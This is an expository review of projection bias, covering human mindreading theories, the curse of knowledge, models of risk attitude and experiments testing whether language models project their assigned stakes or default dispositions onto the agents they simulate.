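# Projection bias when language models simulate agents with different reasoning heuristics and risk attitudes

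## How people and language models predict someone else's choice

Projection bias is the error of predicting that someone else's behaviour will reflect the predictor's own preferences, knowledge or way of reasoning more than the evidence about the other party warrants. A cautious investor who expects strangers to be as cautious as she is may be projecting, and so may an engineer who writes instructions that only engineers can follow. The simulator is the person or model making the prediction, and the target is the person, group or agent whose behaviour is being predicted.

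The error matters for AI because researchers and companies now ask language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, to stand in for other agents. A model may answer a survey as a retired teacher, or forecast how a rival will bid in an auction. The request describes the target only in part, and the model may fill in the rest with its own arithmetic ability, caution and factual knowledge. Philosophers and psychologists studied the human version of this problem long before language models existed.

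### Two accounts of mindreading

Philosophers use "mindreading" to mean working out what other people believe, want and will do next. Simulation theory holds that people do this by using their own minds as a model of the other person's. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman did much to develop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move. She pretends to have the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what to do as she would for herself, and attributes that decision to the opponent. On this view, she needs no general information about how people think and decide.

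Theory-theory, the rival of simulation theory, holds that people predict others' choices from a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work. For example, a chess player might predict an opponent's move by reasoning that beginners usually capture whatever they can. *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, a paper critical of the simulation view, stresses that theory-theory, broadly construed, does not require this knowledge to include lawlike generalisations.

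Both routes can lead to the same answer, so the difference is in how they reach it. The philosopher Susan Hurley defended a definition under which a person simulates another mind only when she reuses a mechanism that normally serves her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who pictures a banana by reusing her visual system. A super-reasoner who built the same picture from detailed knowledge of how vision works would not be simulating.

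Mistakes reveal more than successes about how people make predictions. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) starts with a puzzle about a rubber ring sliding down a spiral waterslide that ends just above the pool. Many people wrongly draw a curved path from the end of the slide to the water, and almost nobody errs in the other direction. Errors that all lean one way suggest that people are using a wrong theory of motion. If they slid a toy ring down a scale model instead, their errors would scatter around the right answer.

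In one experiment that Saxe describes, a four-year-old and an adult know that a round dish holds red and green beads and a square dish holds yellow ones. A bead from the round dish goes into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. Asked what colour the adult thinks it is, most children answer "red". A child who projected her own knowledge would answer "green", and one who successfully simulated the adult's ignorance would say that the adult doesn't know. The children seem to hold a false theory that ignorant people get things wrong. Adults make comparable errors. In a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, husbands and wives took responsibility about equally for the good and the bad events in their marriage, yet each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad. They attributed to their partners a bias that they did not show themselves, which is close to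 the opposite of projection.

Saxe concludes that pure simulation theory cannot be right, and favours a mixture in which a theory of mind sets up and constrains the simulation. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* disputes this and offers simulationist explanations of several of the errors. The dispute matters for studying projection because the two accounts imply different directions of error. A simulator that runs its own decision process on badly adjusted inputs will err towards its own choice, whereas a simulator with a false theory will err towards the prediction of that theory, regardless of its own preferences.

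### Starting from oneself

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed a mechanism to explain why people's estimates of someone else's view are too close to their own. People start from their own view, the anchor, and move away from it in small steps. After each step they ask whether the new estimate could plausibly be the other person's view, and they stop at the first one that could. They therefore tend to stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest their own view.

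In the first of five experiments, students read a story about Tom and then heard a message he had left on a friend's answering machine, recommending a comedian as hilarious. In one version of the story Tom had loved the show; in the other he had hated it, so the message had to be sarcastic. Some students judged what Tom meant, while others predicted how the friend, who did not know the story, would take the message. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), judgments of Tom's meaning averaged 0.61 after the unhappy stories and −0.52 after the happy ones. Predictions for the friend averaged 0.34 and −0.27, so the students adjusted for the friend's ignorance, but more than half of the gap remained. The friend hears the same recording either way, so a correct prediction cannot depend on which story the student read. This is projection in the strict sense because changing only what the students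 knew changed their predictions about the friend.

Students projected their own knowledge onto others more when they were rushed. With a three-second deadline, those who knew that Tom was being sarcastic expected listeners to hear sarcasm in 66% of cases, compared with 50% for students who were told to take their time. After the happy stories, the figures were 28% and 45%. The unhurried students showed no significant bias. A reward for accuracy also reduced the bias. People who tasted Coke and Pepsi from cups whose contents they knew estimated that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell the drinks apart, but only 54.4% when the most accurate guesser stood to win a $50 gift certificate. In a pilot test, half of the uninformed tasters got it right.

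The evidence for the stopping rule comes from the fifth experiment. One group of students estimated what percentage of readers would take an ambiguous e-mail as sincere, and another group gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. After unhappy stories, the plausible range ran from about 59% to 73%, and the single estimates averaged 61%. After happy stories, the range was 64% to 78%, and the single estimates averaged 78%. In both cases the average estimate was at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own reading. Epley and colleagues point out that a weighted average of the two perspectives should have been nearer the middle.

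Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people predict another person's feelings by first estimating how they themselves would react in that person's situation, and then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. People can get the first step wrong by misjudging their own reaction. Economists use "projection bias" for a related mistake, in which people misjudge their own future tastes.

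Knowledge is the easiest thing to study in this way, because an experimenter can hand it out. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figure filled in, and had to estimate what the first group had predicted. The right approach is to ignore the extra figure. Writing I₀ for the information in the report and I₁ for the report plus the actual result, the paper models the informed student's estimate as

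estimate = w × E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) × E(X | I₀),

where E(X | I) is the best forecast of earnings X given information I. At w = 0 the student has set the private knowledge aside completely; at w = 1 the student treats everyone as if they knew it. Suppose the uninformed group predicted $1.20 a share and the company earned $1.60. An informed student who puts the group's prediction at $1.40 has a w of one half.

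The estimates fell between the two extremes. When Camerer and colleagues had other students guess the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, the guesses showed no systematic error, so knowing the earnings caused the bias. The bias persisted even though students were paid for accuracy, and telling them the right answer after each company did not reduce it. This seems to conflict with the cola experiment, but the earnings study had no unpaid group, so it is unclear how large the bias would have been without payment. When informed students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, their bias was about half that of students who judged alone, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active.

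*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) sets out a formal model that predicts a target's beliefs without starting from the simulator's own. It derives them from a record of what the target has encountered, in what order, and from how credible a source. If Sam sees a bag labelled "chocolate" and knows nothing else about it, the model assigns her the belief that it holds chocolate, whatever the simulator knows about the contents. The paper describes what a predictor would have to track to avoid the curse of knowledge. It provides a specification and a working program, not evidence about how people think.

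### Describing an attitude to risk

To tell whether a prediction about someone's preferences has drifted, we need a scale for measuring those preferences. For choices between gambles, the usual starting point is expected value, the sum of a gamble's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50. An agent who cares only about expected value is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble of equal or higher expected value, and a risk-seeking agent prefers a gamble to a sure sum equal to or higher than its expected value.

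Economists describe such attitudes with a utility function u(x), which gives the worth to the agent of receiving x. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility: the same sum as before, with u(x) in place of x. A common choice of function is constant relative risk aversion,

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where r measures the aversion (at r = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of x takes its place). With r = 0 utility is just money. With r = 0.5 it is 2√x, so a second $50 adds less than the first did. For the 50% chance of $100, the expected utility at r = 0.5 is 0.5 × 2√100 = 10. A sure sum c has utility 2√c, which equals 10 when c is $25. A risk-neutral agent therefore accepts no less than $50 in exchange for the gamble, while this agent accepts $25. "Constant relative" means that the proportion holds at any scale: for a 50% chance of $1,000 the same agent accepts $250.

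Real people do not fit a single r very well. In prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth. The value function is v(x) = x^α for gains and −λ(−x)^α for losses, with λ above 1 because losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A weighting function replaces the probabilities:

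π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ below 1, the weighting function inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains were α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, which turn a 1% chance into a weight of about 0.055 and a 99% chance into about 0.91. A 1% chance of $200 is then worth about $7 to the agent, above its expected value of $2, and a 99% chance of $200 is worth about $180, below its expected value of $198. The pattern reverses for losses. Together, these make up the fourfold pattern of risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses.

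All of this assumes that people weigh all the available information, but they often use a heuristic, a shortcut rule that ignores some of it. Someone who compares only the worst outcomes will take a sure $1 over a 50% chance of $100, which looks like extreme risk aversion. But she will also take the sure $1 over a 99% chance of $100, which the agent with r = 0.5 would value at about $98. It takes a series of choices to distinguish a heuristic from a risk attitude, and a simulator that gets the target's risk attitude roughly right can still get the heuristic wrong.

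### What people expect of other people's gambles

Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, gave 99 students at the University of Chicago a series of choices between a coin flip for $2,000 and a sure sum between $400 and $1,600. The students also predicted the choices of someone like most American college students. An index from 1 to 8 summarised the answers, with 4.5 meaning risk-neutral. The students' own choices scored well below 4.5, which means they were risk-averse. Their predictions for the other person were much closer to 4.5 than their own choices were, both when the money was a prize and when it was a fine.

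Had the students simply assumed that others were like themselves (the false consensus effect in its crudest form), there would have been no gap. A stereotype of Americans as adventurous might explain one, but in a follow-up the gap was just as large when the target was "other students on this campus". It disappeared when students in a dining hall predicted for whoever was sitting closest. In a third experiment, an offer of $50 for perfectly accurate predictions did not remove the gap for the average student on campus. Hsee and Weber explain the pattern by feelings. People feel their own dread of a risk vividly, and they can lend that dread to a person they see, but less easily to an abstraction. Where the feeling is missing they fall back on neutrality:

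predicted attitude = w × own attitude + (1 − w) × risk neutrality,

with a smaller w for abstract targets.

The formula has the same form as the one for the curse of knowledge, but the second term is different. In the earnings experiment, it was the correct answer, so any weight on the simulator's own position was a mistake. Here it is a default that fits hardly anyone, and the more weight the students put on it, the further their predictions moved from both their own choices and the truth. The overall error is therefore not projection, though projection may be part of it. Students who took more risks predicted more risk-taking by others. When the target was abstract, the correlation was 0.70 for losses and 0.37 for gains. This fits projection, but a student's own taste for risk is also reasonable evidence about other students.

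Later experiments found that people predict others will be closer to risk-neutral than they are, both where people seek risk and where they avoid it. In four studies by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), reported in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk*, people predicted a weaker version of the fourfold pattern. In one task, participants named the amount of cash worth as much as a lottery ticket with either a 0.001 or a 0.99 chance of winning $4,000. Predictions of other people's amounts were closer to expected value than the amounts people gave for themselves, and participants who rated themselves as more empathetic predicted more accurately.

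Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, extended this to losses and to a wider range of probabilities. They assigned 138 students either to choose for themselves or to predict a partner's choices in 90 problems. Each problem offered a gamble and a sure amount with the same expected value. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between them, so a 0.50 share of risky choices indicates risk neutrality. They dropped five predictors who reported afterwards that they had been choosing for themselves.

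| Type of gamble | Risky choices, own | Risky choices, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, probability below 50% | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Gain, probability 50% or more | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Loss, probability below 50% | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Loss, probability 50% or more | 0.66 | 0.58 |

All four predictions are closer to 0.50 than the choices are. The predictors also underestimated how elated or disappointed their partners expected to feel, and Sun and colleagues attribute the error mainly to that. Some of the pull towards neutrality may instead be uncertainty, since a predictor who guessed at random would also score 0.50. The pricing task is less open to this objection because random sums of money have no particular reason to cluster around the expected value.

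These findings complicate any test for projection of risk attitudes. Suppose a target would accept $25 in place of the 50% chance of $100, but a simulator predicts $35. If the simulator would also accept $25, the prediction is further from its own choice, so a pull towards risk neutrality explains the error better than projection does. If the simulator is risk-neutral and would accept only $50 or more, both explanations predict an error in the same direction, and the test can't separate them. This problem applies to any language model that tends to choose by expected value.

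### How a language model plays a person

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) builds simulation theory into a machine. The researchers trained an agent by trial and reward to collect food on a small grid. They then used its networks as the starting point for a system that watched a second agent, which had learned to head for an edge of the grid. A penalty kept the watching system close to the food collector's settings, so that it modelled the second agent as a variation on itself. After 35 episodes, it imitated the second agent far better than random movement would, even though a randomly moving decoy shared the grid. Kuhn and colleagues did not test the system as the observer and target became less alike, which is when projection would start to matter.

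A language model uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, to continue a recipe, a court judgment or an interview with a dairy farmer. Given the text so far, the weights yield a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model has no separate agent inside it for the farmer, at least not by design. It produces the farmer's answers only from the words that are likely to come next, given that a farmer is speaking.

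A base model has had only this training in continuing text. Given the first half of an interview, it produces a plausible second half, including mistakes and prejudices if the earlier text makes them likely. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give approved answers, using example replies and rewards for good ones. The result is a post-trained model, which many papers call "aligned". By default, it answers as a fairly steady character, a helpful and well-informed assistant. A model's default disposition is how it chooses when nobody has assigned it a persona. This disposition is the closest thing a model has to an attitude of its own, and projection would pull the other characters it plays towards it. For example, a model that was rewarded for correct arithmetic may still do the arithmetic when it plays someone who never would.

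A persona prompt tells the model whom to play, for example "You are a 58-year-old bus driver who rents her flat and has never owned a share." The prompt changes which continuations are likely, but it does not make the model think like a bus driver, and it omits most of what would determine her choice in a gamble. Adding "you dislike risk" leaves the degree of risk aversion open. She would dislike risk with either r = 0.3 or r = 0.7, but she would accept about $37 in place of a 50% chance of $100 in the first case and about $10 in the second. The figure the model gives depends on its weights. It may reflect what the training text contains about people like her, in which case the model is doing roughly what theory-theory describes, or it may reflect the assistant's own habits. A wrong answer is not enough to tell which of these produced it.

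Researchers can ask a language model to predict what someone, such as a bus driver offered a bet, would choose, or they can ask it to play her and make the choice. When asked to predict, the model usually answers in the assistant's voice, can draw openly on general facts about bus drivers, and can give odds, such as that six in ten such women would refuse the bet. When asked to play her, it gives a single choice, so researchers have to run the prompt many times and count the answers to get the odds. Predicting sounds like applying a theory and playing sounds like simulation, but the same weights produce both answers, and researchers cannot tell from the form of the question what computation took place. Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model playing the bus driver calculates expected value there, that is a good hint that it is reasoning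 as the assistant rather than as her, though the written reasoning may not match the process that led to the answer. A model that is accurate in one format is also not guaranteed to be accurate in the other.

In games and negotiations, the prompt often assigns the model a stake (its own payoffs or preferences) and asks it to forecast what the other side will do. The forecast can then drift towards that stake or towards the model's default disposition. An experimenter who varies only the stake will detect the first kind of drift but miss the second.

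## What counts as projection and how it is tested

Economists have a formula for projection bias, though they wrote it for people who predict their own tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, consider someone whose tastes depend on her state, such as being hungry or full. She is now in state s′ and wants to know how much she will enjoy consuming c later, in state s. Her true future utility will be u(c, s), but she predicts

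predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she expects her present tastes to last. In between, she knows which way her tastes will change but underestimates by how much.

Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Among workers who were hungry and expected to be hungry again, 78% chose an unhealthy snack. Among those who had just eaten and expected to be full, 26% did. Without projection bias, hungry workers who expected to be full would also have chosen unhealthy snacks 26% of the time, but 42% of them did. That is 16 points of the 52-point gap between the first two groups, so α is about 0.31. Among full workers who expected to be hungry, 56% chose an unhealthy snack instead of 78%, so α is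 about 0.42. Loewenstein and colleagues warn that a single α is too restrictive for a general definition, because the bias may differ between hunger and addiction, or between hungry and full people.

The same arithmetic works for predictions about other people. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some of their participants. On average, owners asked $6.37 for a mug and buyers offered $1.85. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie nearly halfway between the other side's real price and the guesser's own, with weights on the guesser's own price of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for buyers.

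Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato (2021), in *Projection of Private Values in Auctions*, apply the formula explicitly to bidders. A bidder perceives a rival's valuation as α times his own plus (1 − α) times the rival's true one. In their example, Bruce and Sheila bid for a flat in Melbourne that people value at A$500,000 on average. It is worth $300,000 to Bruce and $700,000 to Sheila. If α is one half, Bruce would expect a typical rival to value it at $400,000, and Sheila would expect $600,000. Both would also expect rivals' valuations to vary less than they do, which matters when one model plays a whole population. The paper distinguishes this projection of tastes from projection of information, in which a bidder overestimates how much of his own information others have. For example, Bruce could wrongly assume that Sheila knows his valuation without assuming that she shares it.

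For a simulator and a target, the formula needs one change:

prediction = (1 − w) × what the evidence supports + w × the simulator's own value.

Projection is judged against the evidence given to the simulator rather than the truth about the person, because a simulator can be wrong without being biased. If a bus driver once lost her savings in a casino and nothing in the prompt hints at it, a simulator that overestimates her appetite for gambling has made a mistake but has not projected.

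An experimenter can measure w without knowing what the evidence supports. Suppose two copies of a model read the same transcript of a job negotiation and estimate how many of the applicant's 100 points depend on pay. The experimenter assigns each copy its own stake, with pay worth 50 points to the first and 10 to the second. The first copy estimates 35 points for the applicant and the second estimates 25. Because both read the same transcript, the evidence term cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so w = (35 − 25)/(50 − 10) = 0.25. Putting w back into the formula shows that the model would have estimated 30 with no pull from its stake.

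If the applicant's true figure is 45, the model has misread the transcript by 15 points, and projection then moves the higher-stake copy's estimate up 5 points to 35 and the other copy's down 5 points to 25. The higher-stake copy looks like the better judge only because its own payoffs happen to be closer to the applicant's.

### Errors that look like projection

The bus driver in the earlier example would accept $25 in place of a 50% chance of $100. A model that would itself require $50 predicts that she will require $45. This prediction is close to the model's own choice, but at least five explanations fit it, and they differ in what would change it.

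| Explanation of the $45 | What should change the prediction |
|---|---|
| Projection | A change in what the model itself would accept |
| Wrong theory of people, such as "people go by expected value" | A change in the gamble's expected value, for almost any target |
| Stereotype of bus drivers | A different job in the description |
| Socially approved answer | A change in which answer sounds sensible or respectable |
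| Noise | Asking again |

A prediction shows projection if it moves towards the simulator's own value when that value changes and the evidence stays fixed.

Some of these explanations are hard to separate in a language model. A post-trained model's own choice will often be the approved one. Noise usually cancels out over many repetitions, but not near the end of a scale. If 3% of people would actually take a bet, most random errors will make the estimate too high.

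Another problem, more pressing with language models than with people, is that any number in a prompt may pull an estimate towards it, no matter whose number it is. To rule this out, an experimenter can show the model the same payoffs again, but describe them as an unrelated stranger's. If the estimate moves just as far, the model is reacting to the text of the prompt, and the shift is not evidence of projection.

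### When one's own choice is good evidence

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and two colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large board that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated that about 62% of students would do it, while those who declined estimated 29%, so at least one group had to be wrong. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others would choose as they do.

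Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this pattern need not involve any error, and restated the case in *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999). Suppose a student has no idea what share p of students would wear the board, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She then observes one student, herself, who says yes. That observation is four times as likely if p is 80% as it is if p is 20%, so by Bayes's rule each possible share gains weight in proportion to p. Her new expectation is

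∫ p × p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After k yeses among n students the general result is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 2/3 for one yes out of one and 1/3 for one refusal. Two faultless reasoners who know only their own choices should therefore disagree by 33 points, which is the gap that the Stanford students showed.

If a yes counts as 100% and a no as 0%, a perfectly rational student's estimate of 2/3 equals (1 − 1/3) × 50% + 1/3 × 100%, so she appears to project with a weight w of one third. Her own choice is part of the evidence, so only weight beyond what it justifies is projection.

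Dawes sees no reason why the student should be less informative about Stanford students than the student who came before her, even though she did not draw herself at random. If a sample of one taught her nothing, neither would a sample of 100,000, since she could take it in one student at a time. He also reports that using oneself as evidence can help. Oregon students who guessed how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire were quite accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they guessed that it differed. Whether it helps depends on who is predicting. Dawes cites a study by Hoch in which consumers gave their own answers too little weight when they predicted other consumers, whereas MBA students' answers were negatively related to those of consumers and were therefore misleading.

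Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accept that a person's own answer is evidence of how others will answer, and ask whether people give it more weight than a stranger's. In one experiment, 97 students agreed or disagreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly." They also learned how one randomly chosen person had answered, and estimated what percentage of people would agree. Their own answers shifted the final estimates by 21 points, and the stranger's answer shifted them by less than 10. Students whose answer differed from the stranger's all had the same statistical evidence, one yes and one no, but those who had agreed gave an average estimate of 59%, and those who had disagreed gave 47%.

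Another experiment gave students much more information about others. They read about the Stanford study, said whether they would have worn the board, and estimated how many students did. They then heard about one, three and finally 20 participants met at random, all of whom had agreed to wear it. At the start, the average estimates of students who would have worn the board and those who would have refused differed by 20 points. After 20 identical reports, they still differed by 15 points. Under the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), changing one answer among n moves the estimate by 1/(n + 2), which is about 4.5 points for n = 20.

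Part of that gap arises because people neglect other people's answers. Krueger and Clement ran a version with red and blue chips in an urn, where nobody has a personal stake. After one blue chip was drawn, the expected share of blue should have risen from 50% to 67%, but three quarters of the participants left it at 50%. People underuse small samples of many kinds, but the bias is egocentric because they make an exception when the sample is themselves.

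The effect also persisted in a test with 40 personality statements when Krueger and Clement warned students about it or showed them the correct percentage after each estimate. It survived a statistical correction for how socially desirable each statement was, so social desirability is unlikely to explain it. Yet the students' estimates were slightly correlated with the true percentages only because of their own answers, and statistically removing those answers reduced the correlation from 0.07 to 0.01. Students gave their own answers too much weight, but ignoring them would have been worse. Dawes accepts this version of the effect, so the two sides ended up fairly close. They agree that it is rational to treat your own answer as evidence, but not to give it more weight than a comparable stranger's.

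Projection of this kind is common in people but not universal. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite experiments in which it persisted even though participants could look up what others had chosen with little effort. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found no sign of it among 73 people who alternated between making their own choices and predicting someone else's. Across eight measures, the correlations between people's own preferences and those they attributed to others ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was significant. A sample of that size would often miss a true correlation of 0.2, so the result is better evidence against strong projection than against weak projection.

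### Whether the defence covers a language model

Dawes asked why the student should be less informative than the one before her. When the predictor is a language model, the answer is that it does not belong to the population it is predicting. A model that declines every bet because its training favoured caution may be as poor a guide to bus drivers as Hoch's MBA students were to consumers.

The model's training text also contains far more than 20 reports about other people. If it contained the equivalent of 1,000 relevant answers, the model's own choice should move its estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. A large effect of the model's own disposition would then be hard to justify as inference.

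The defence is stronger where the text contains little relevant information, as with a new product or an unusual gamble. A model's weights condense what many people wrote, so its first inclination may roughly summarise how people react to similar things. Relying on that inclination could then be reasonable, even though the model is not one of the people it simulates. How much the model should rely on it depends on how far later training has moved it away from the human pattern, and the model has no obvious way to find that out.

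This makes agreement between a model's views and its predictions difficult to interpret. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of many statements and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. A model that projected its opinions would show this much agreement, but so would a well-informed model with w = 0, since most people agree with much of common sense.

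Assigning the model a stake avoids much of this problem. When an experimenter picks the model's payoffs, those payoffs carry no information about the target, so they should not influence the model's predictions. The most direct tests on language models therefore assign the model a choice or a payoff table and leave its default disposition alone.

### Telling a model what it has chosen

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four stories from Ross's research to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all long superseded. Each story ends in a choice: whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, sign a form at a supermarket, pay or contest a speeding ticket that contains a mistake, or vote for or against a space programme.

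The models played 40 students who differed in name, nationality and gender. When the models could choose freely, their choices were too uniform to study. For example, GPT-4 chose to write the term paper alone in all 40 cases, so there were no opposite choices for comparison. Choi and colleagues therefore told the model which option it had chosen, ran every story with both options, and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimated support for an option was when the prompt gave that option as the model's own choice.

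| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Twelve of the 16 model results are statistically significant, and none is negative. Their average is about 11 points, compared with 19 for the students. The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence because Choi and colleagues turned off the models' random sampling. The 40 answers in each cell differ only through small changes in the persona, so they are closer to one answer repeated 40 times than to answers from 40 people.

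The direction of the gap fits projection, but two other explanations remain possible. One is that a model playing a student who has decided to sign may treat that decision as one observation of how students behave, as Dawes recommends. With no other information, this would justify a gap of up to 33 points, which only Mixtral's gap of 40.5 exceeds. The justified gap should be much smaller for a model trained on so much human text, but its exact size is unknown.

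The estimates may also follow whatever the prompt emphasises. When Choi and colleagues added an argument against the assigned choice, the gap in the supermarket story changed sign in all four models and ranged from −3 to −33 points. The models now expected more support for the option they had supposedly rejected. A firmly held stake should not flip so easily, and a general pull from the text would explain it better. (Prompts that asked for repeated reasoning had mixed effects.)

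The speeding-ticket story gives some evidence of the models' default disposition. When GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral played students and were free to choose, they contested the ticket in all 40 cases. Yet they estimated that between 56% and 70% of people would pay the fine, the more law-abiding choice, even when the prompt assigned them the choice to contest. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training shaped these estimates. If so, the socially approved answer overrode projection in this story.

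### Changing only the reader's payoffs

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a cleaner test. They had models from two families negotiate job offers and supplier contracts in 160 pairs. Each negotiator had a private table dividing 100 points among five issues. The researchers knew both tables, so they could score any estimate of a partner's priorities against the true values.

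After the negotiations, Li and colleagues froze the transcripts and asked a reader model what one of the parties cared about. For the projection test, the reader was an outsider with its own stake in such deals. They used an outsider because giving a negotiator a new table afterwards would have made its recorded offers look inconsistent, and the model might have reacted to that. The outsider saw the same transcript twice, once with a table that matched the partner's and once with a table that opposed it.

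The reader correctly named the partner's top priority in 66.6% of cases with the matching table and 51.6% with the opposed table. The 15-point difference has a 95% interval of 10.9 to 19.1, and it ranged from 13.8 to 17.5 points across the four combinations of model family and seat. Since nothing about the partner changed, a reader that relied on the transcript alone would have scored the same with both tables.

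These figures could be explained by a simple model in which the reader names its own top priority in a fraction q of cases and otherwise reads the transcript, with accuracy a. Its own priority is always right with the matching table and always wrong with the opposed table, so it scores q + (1 − q)a with the first and (1 − q)a with the second. The difference between the two scores gives q = 0.15, and a is then about 61%. Under the same model, the original negotiators should score about the same as the reader with the opposed table, because the two sides had different top priorities in every scenario and a negotiator that names its own is always wrong. When Li and colleagues asked from the negotiator's position, the score was 51.2%.

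The audit also tested some rival explanations. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive or accommodating tone, with the same offers, changed accuracy by 5.3 points. Describing the partner as senior or junior changed it by 0.0 points (interval −2.8 to 2.8), so a stereotype about seniority can't explain the errors about priorities in these transcripts. However, the reader predicted that senior partners would hold out for about one point more on a 100-point scale, although the transcript contained no evidence for this.

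The effect of the reader's payoffs was just as selective. They changed the priorities that the reader attributed to the partner but hardly changed its estimate of the partner's walk-away point, which was off by about 22 points with either payoff table. With either table, the reader spotted the issue on which both parties wanted the same outcome only about 35% of the time. Most of the reader's errors were therefore not projection, at least not from the stake the researchers varied. Its stated confidence did not help identify the errors, averaging 0.54 when it had the top priority right and 0.52 when it had it wrong.

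Projection of information is harder to identify in the audit. Each negotiator was asked what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. The answer was the negotiator's true priority in 68.8% of cases, as though the partner could see its table, but it matched the partner's actual belief in 72.5% of cases, and the difference was not significant. Naming the true priority does not necessarily show projection, because a negotiator that has made its priority clear in conversation has good reason to expect the partner to know it.

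This is the strongest evidence so far that an assigned stake can distort a language model's view of someone else. Dawes's defence is not convincing here, because an outsider's stake in similar deals might be weak evidence of what people in such deals want, but a transcript of the partner's own offers should outweigh it. A more serious alternative is that models' answers are swayed by text in the prompt generally. Li and colleagues did not test the same table with a stranger as its owner, so their result cannot show how much depends on the payoffs being the reader's own. They also used a single reader model for all 2,880 questions, so another model might project more, less or not at all.

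### The missing test

The experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues varied only the stake assigned to the model, so neither could detect bias from the model's default disposition. That bias matters when the model has no stake, such as when a company asks it how customers will react to an insurance offer.

A direct test would change the model's own attitude to risk while keeping the prompt the same. A researcher would first measure the model's choices in a series of gambles. She would then make the model more or less cautious, either by training it on examples of safe or risky choices or by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs. She would then ask the original and altered models to forecast the same targets' choices from the same descriptions. Suppose the training lowers the sum the model itself would accept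 in place of a 50% chance of $100 from $45 to $25, and its forecast for the bus driver falls from $35 to $30. The model's own value has moved by $20 and its forecast by $5, so w is 0.25.

It is difficult to change a model's risk attitude without also changing its beliefs about other people. Training on thousands of cautious choices may also teach the model that people are cautious, and its forecasts of how often others gamble would then fall because of that belief rather than projection. The researcher could check for this by asking the model for published facts, such as the share of participants who took the gamble in a well-known experiment. If its recall of those figures also shifted, the training had changed more than its risk attitude. She would also need targets whose past choices the prompt describes in detail. Projection should shrink as that evidence grows, whereas a habit of answering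 "take the sure thing" would affect forecasts for all targets alike.

A brief search of work up to December 2026 found no experiment of this kind. The closest is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk. It measured the models' own choices in two gambling-like tasks and their self-descriptions in two questionnaires, but not their predictions about anyone else.

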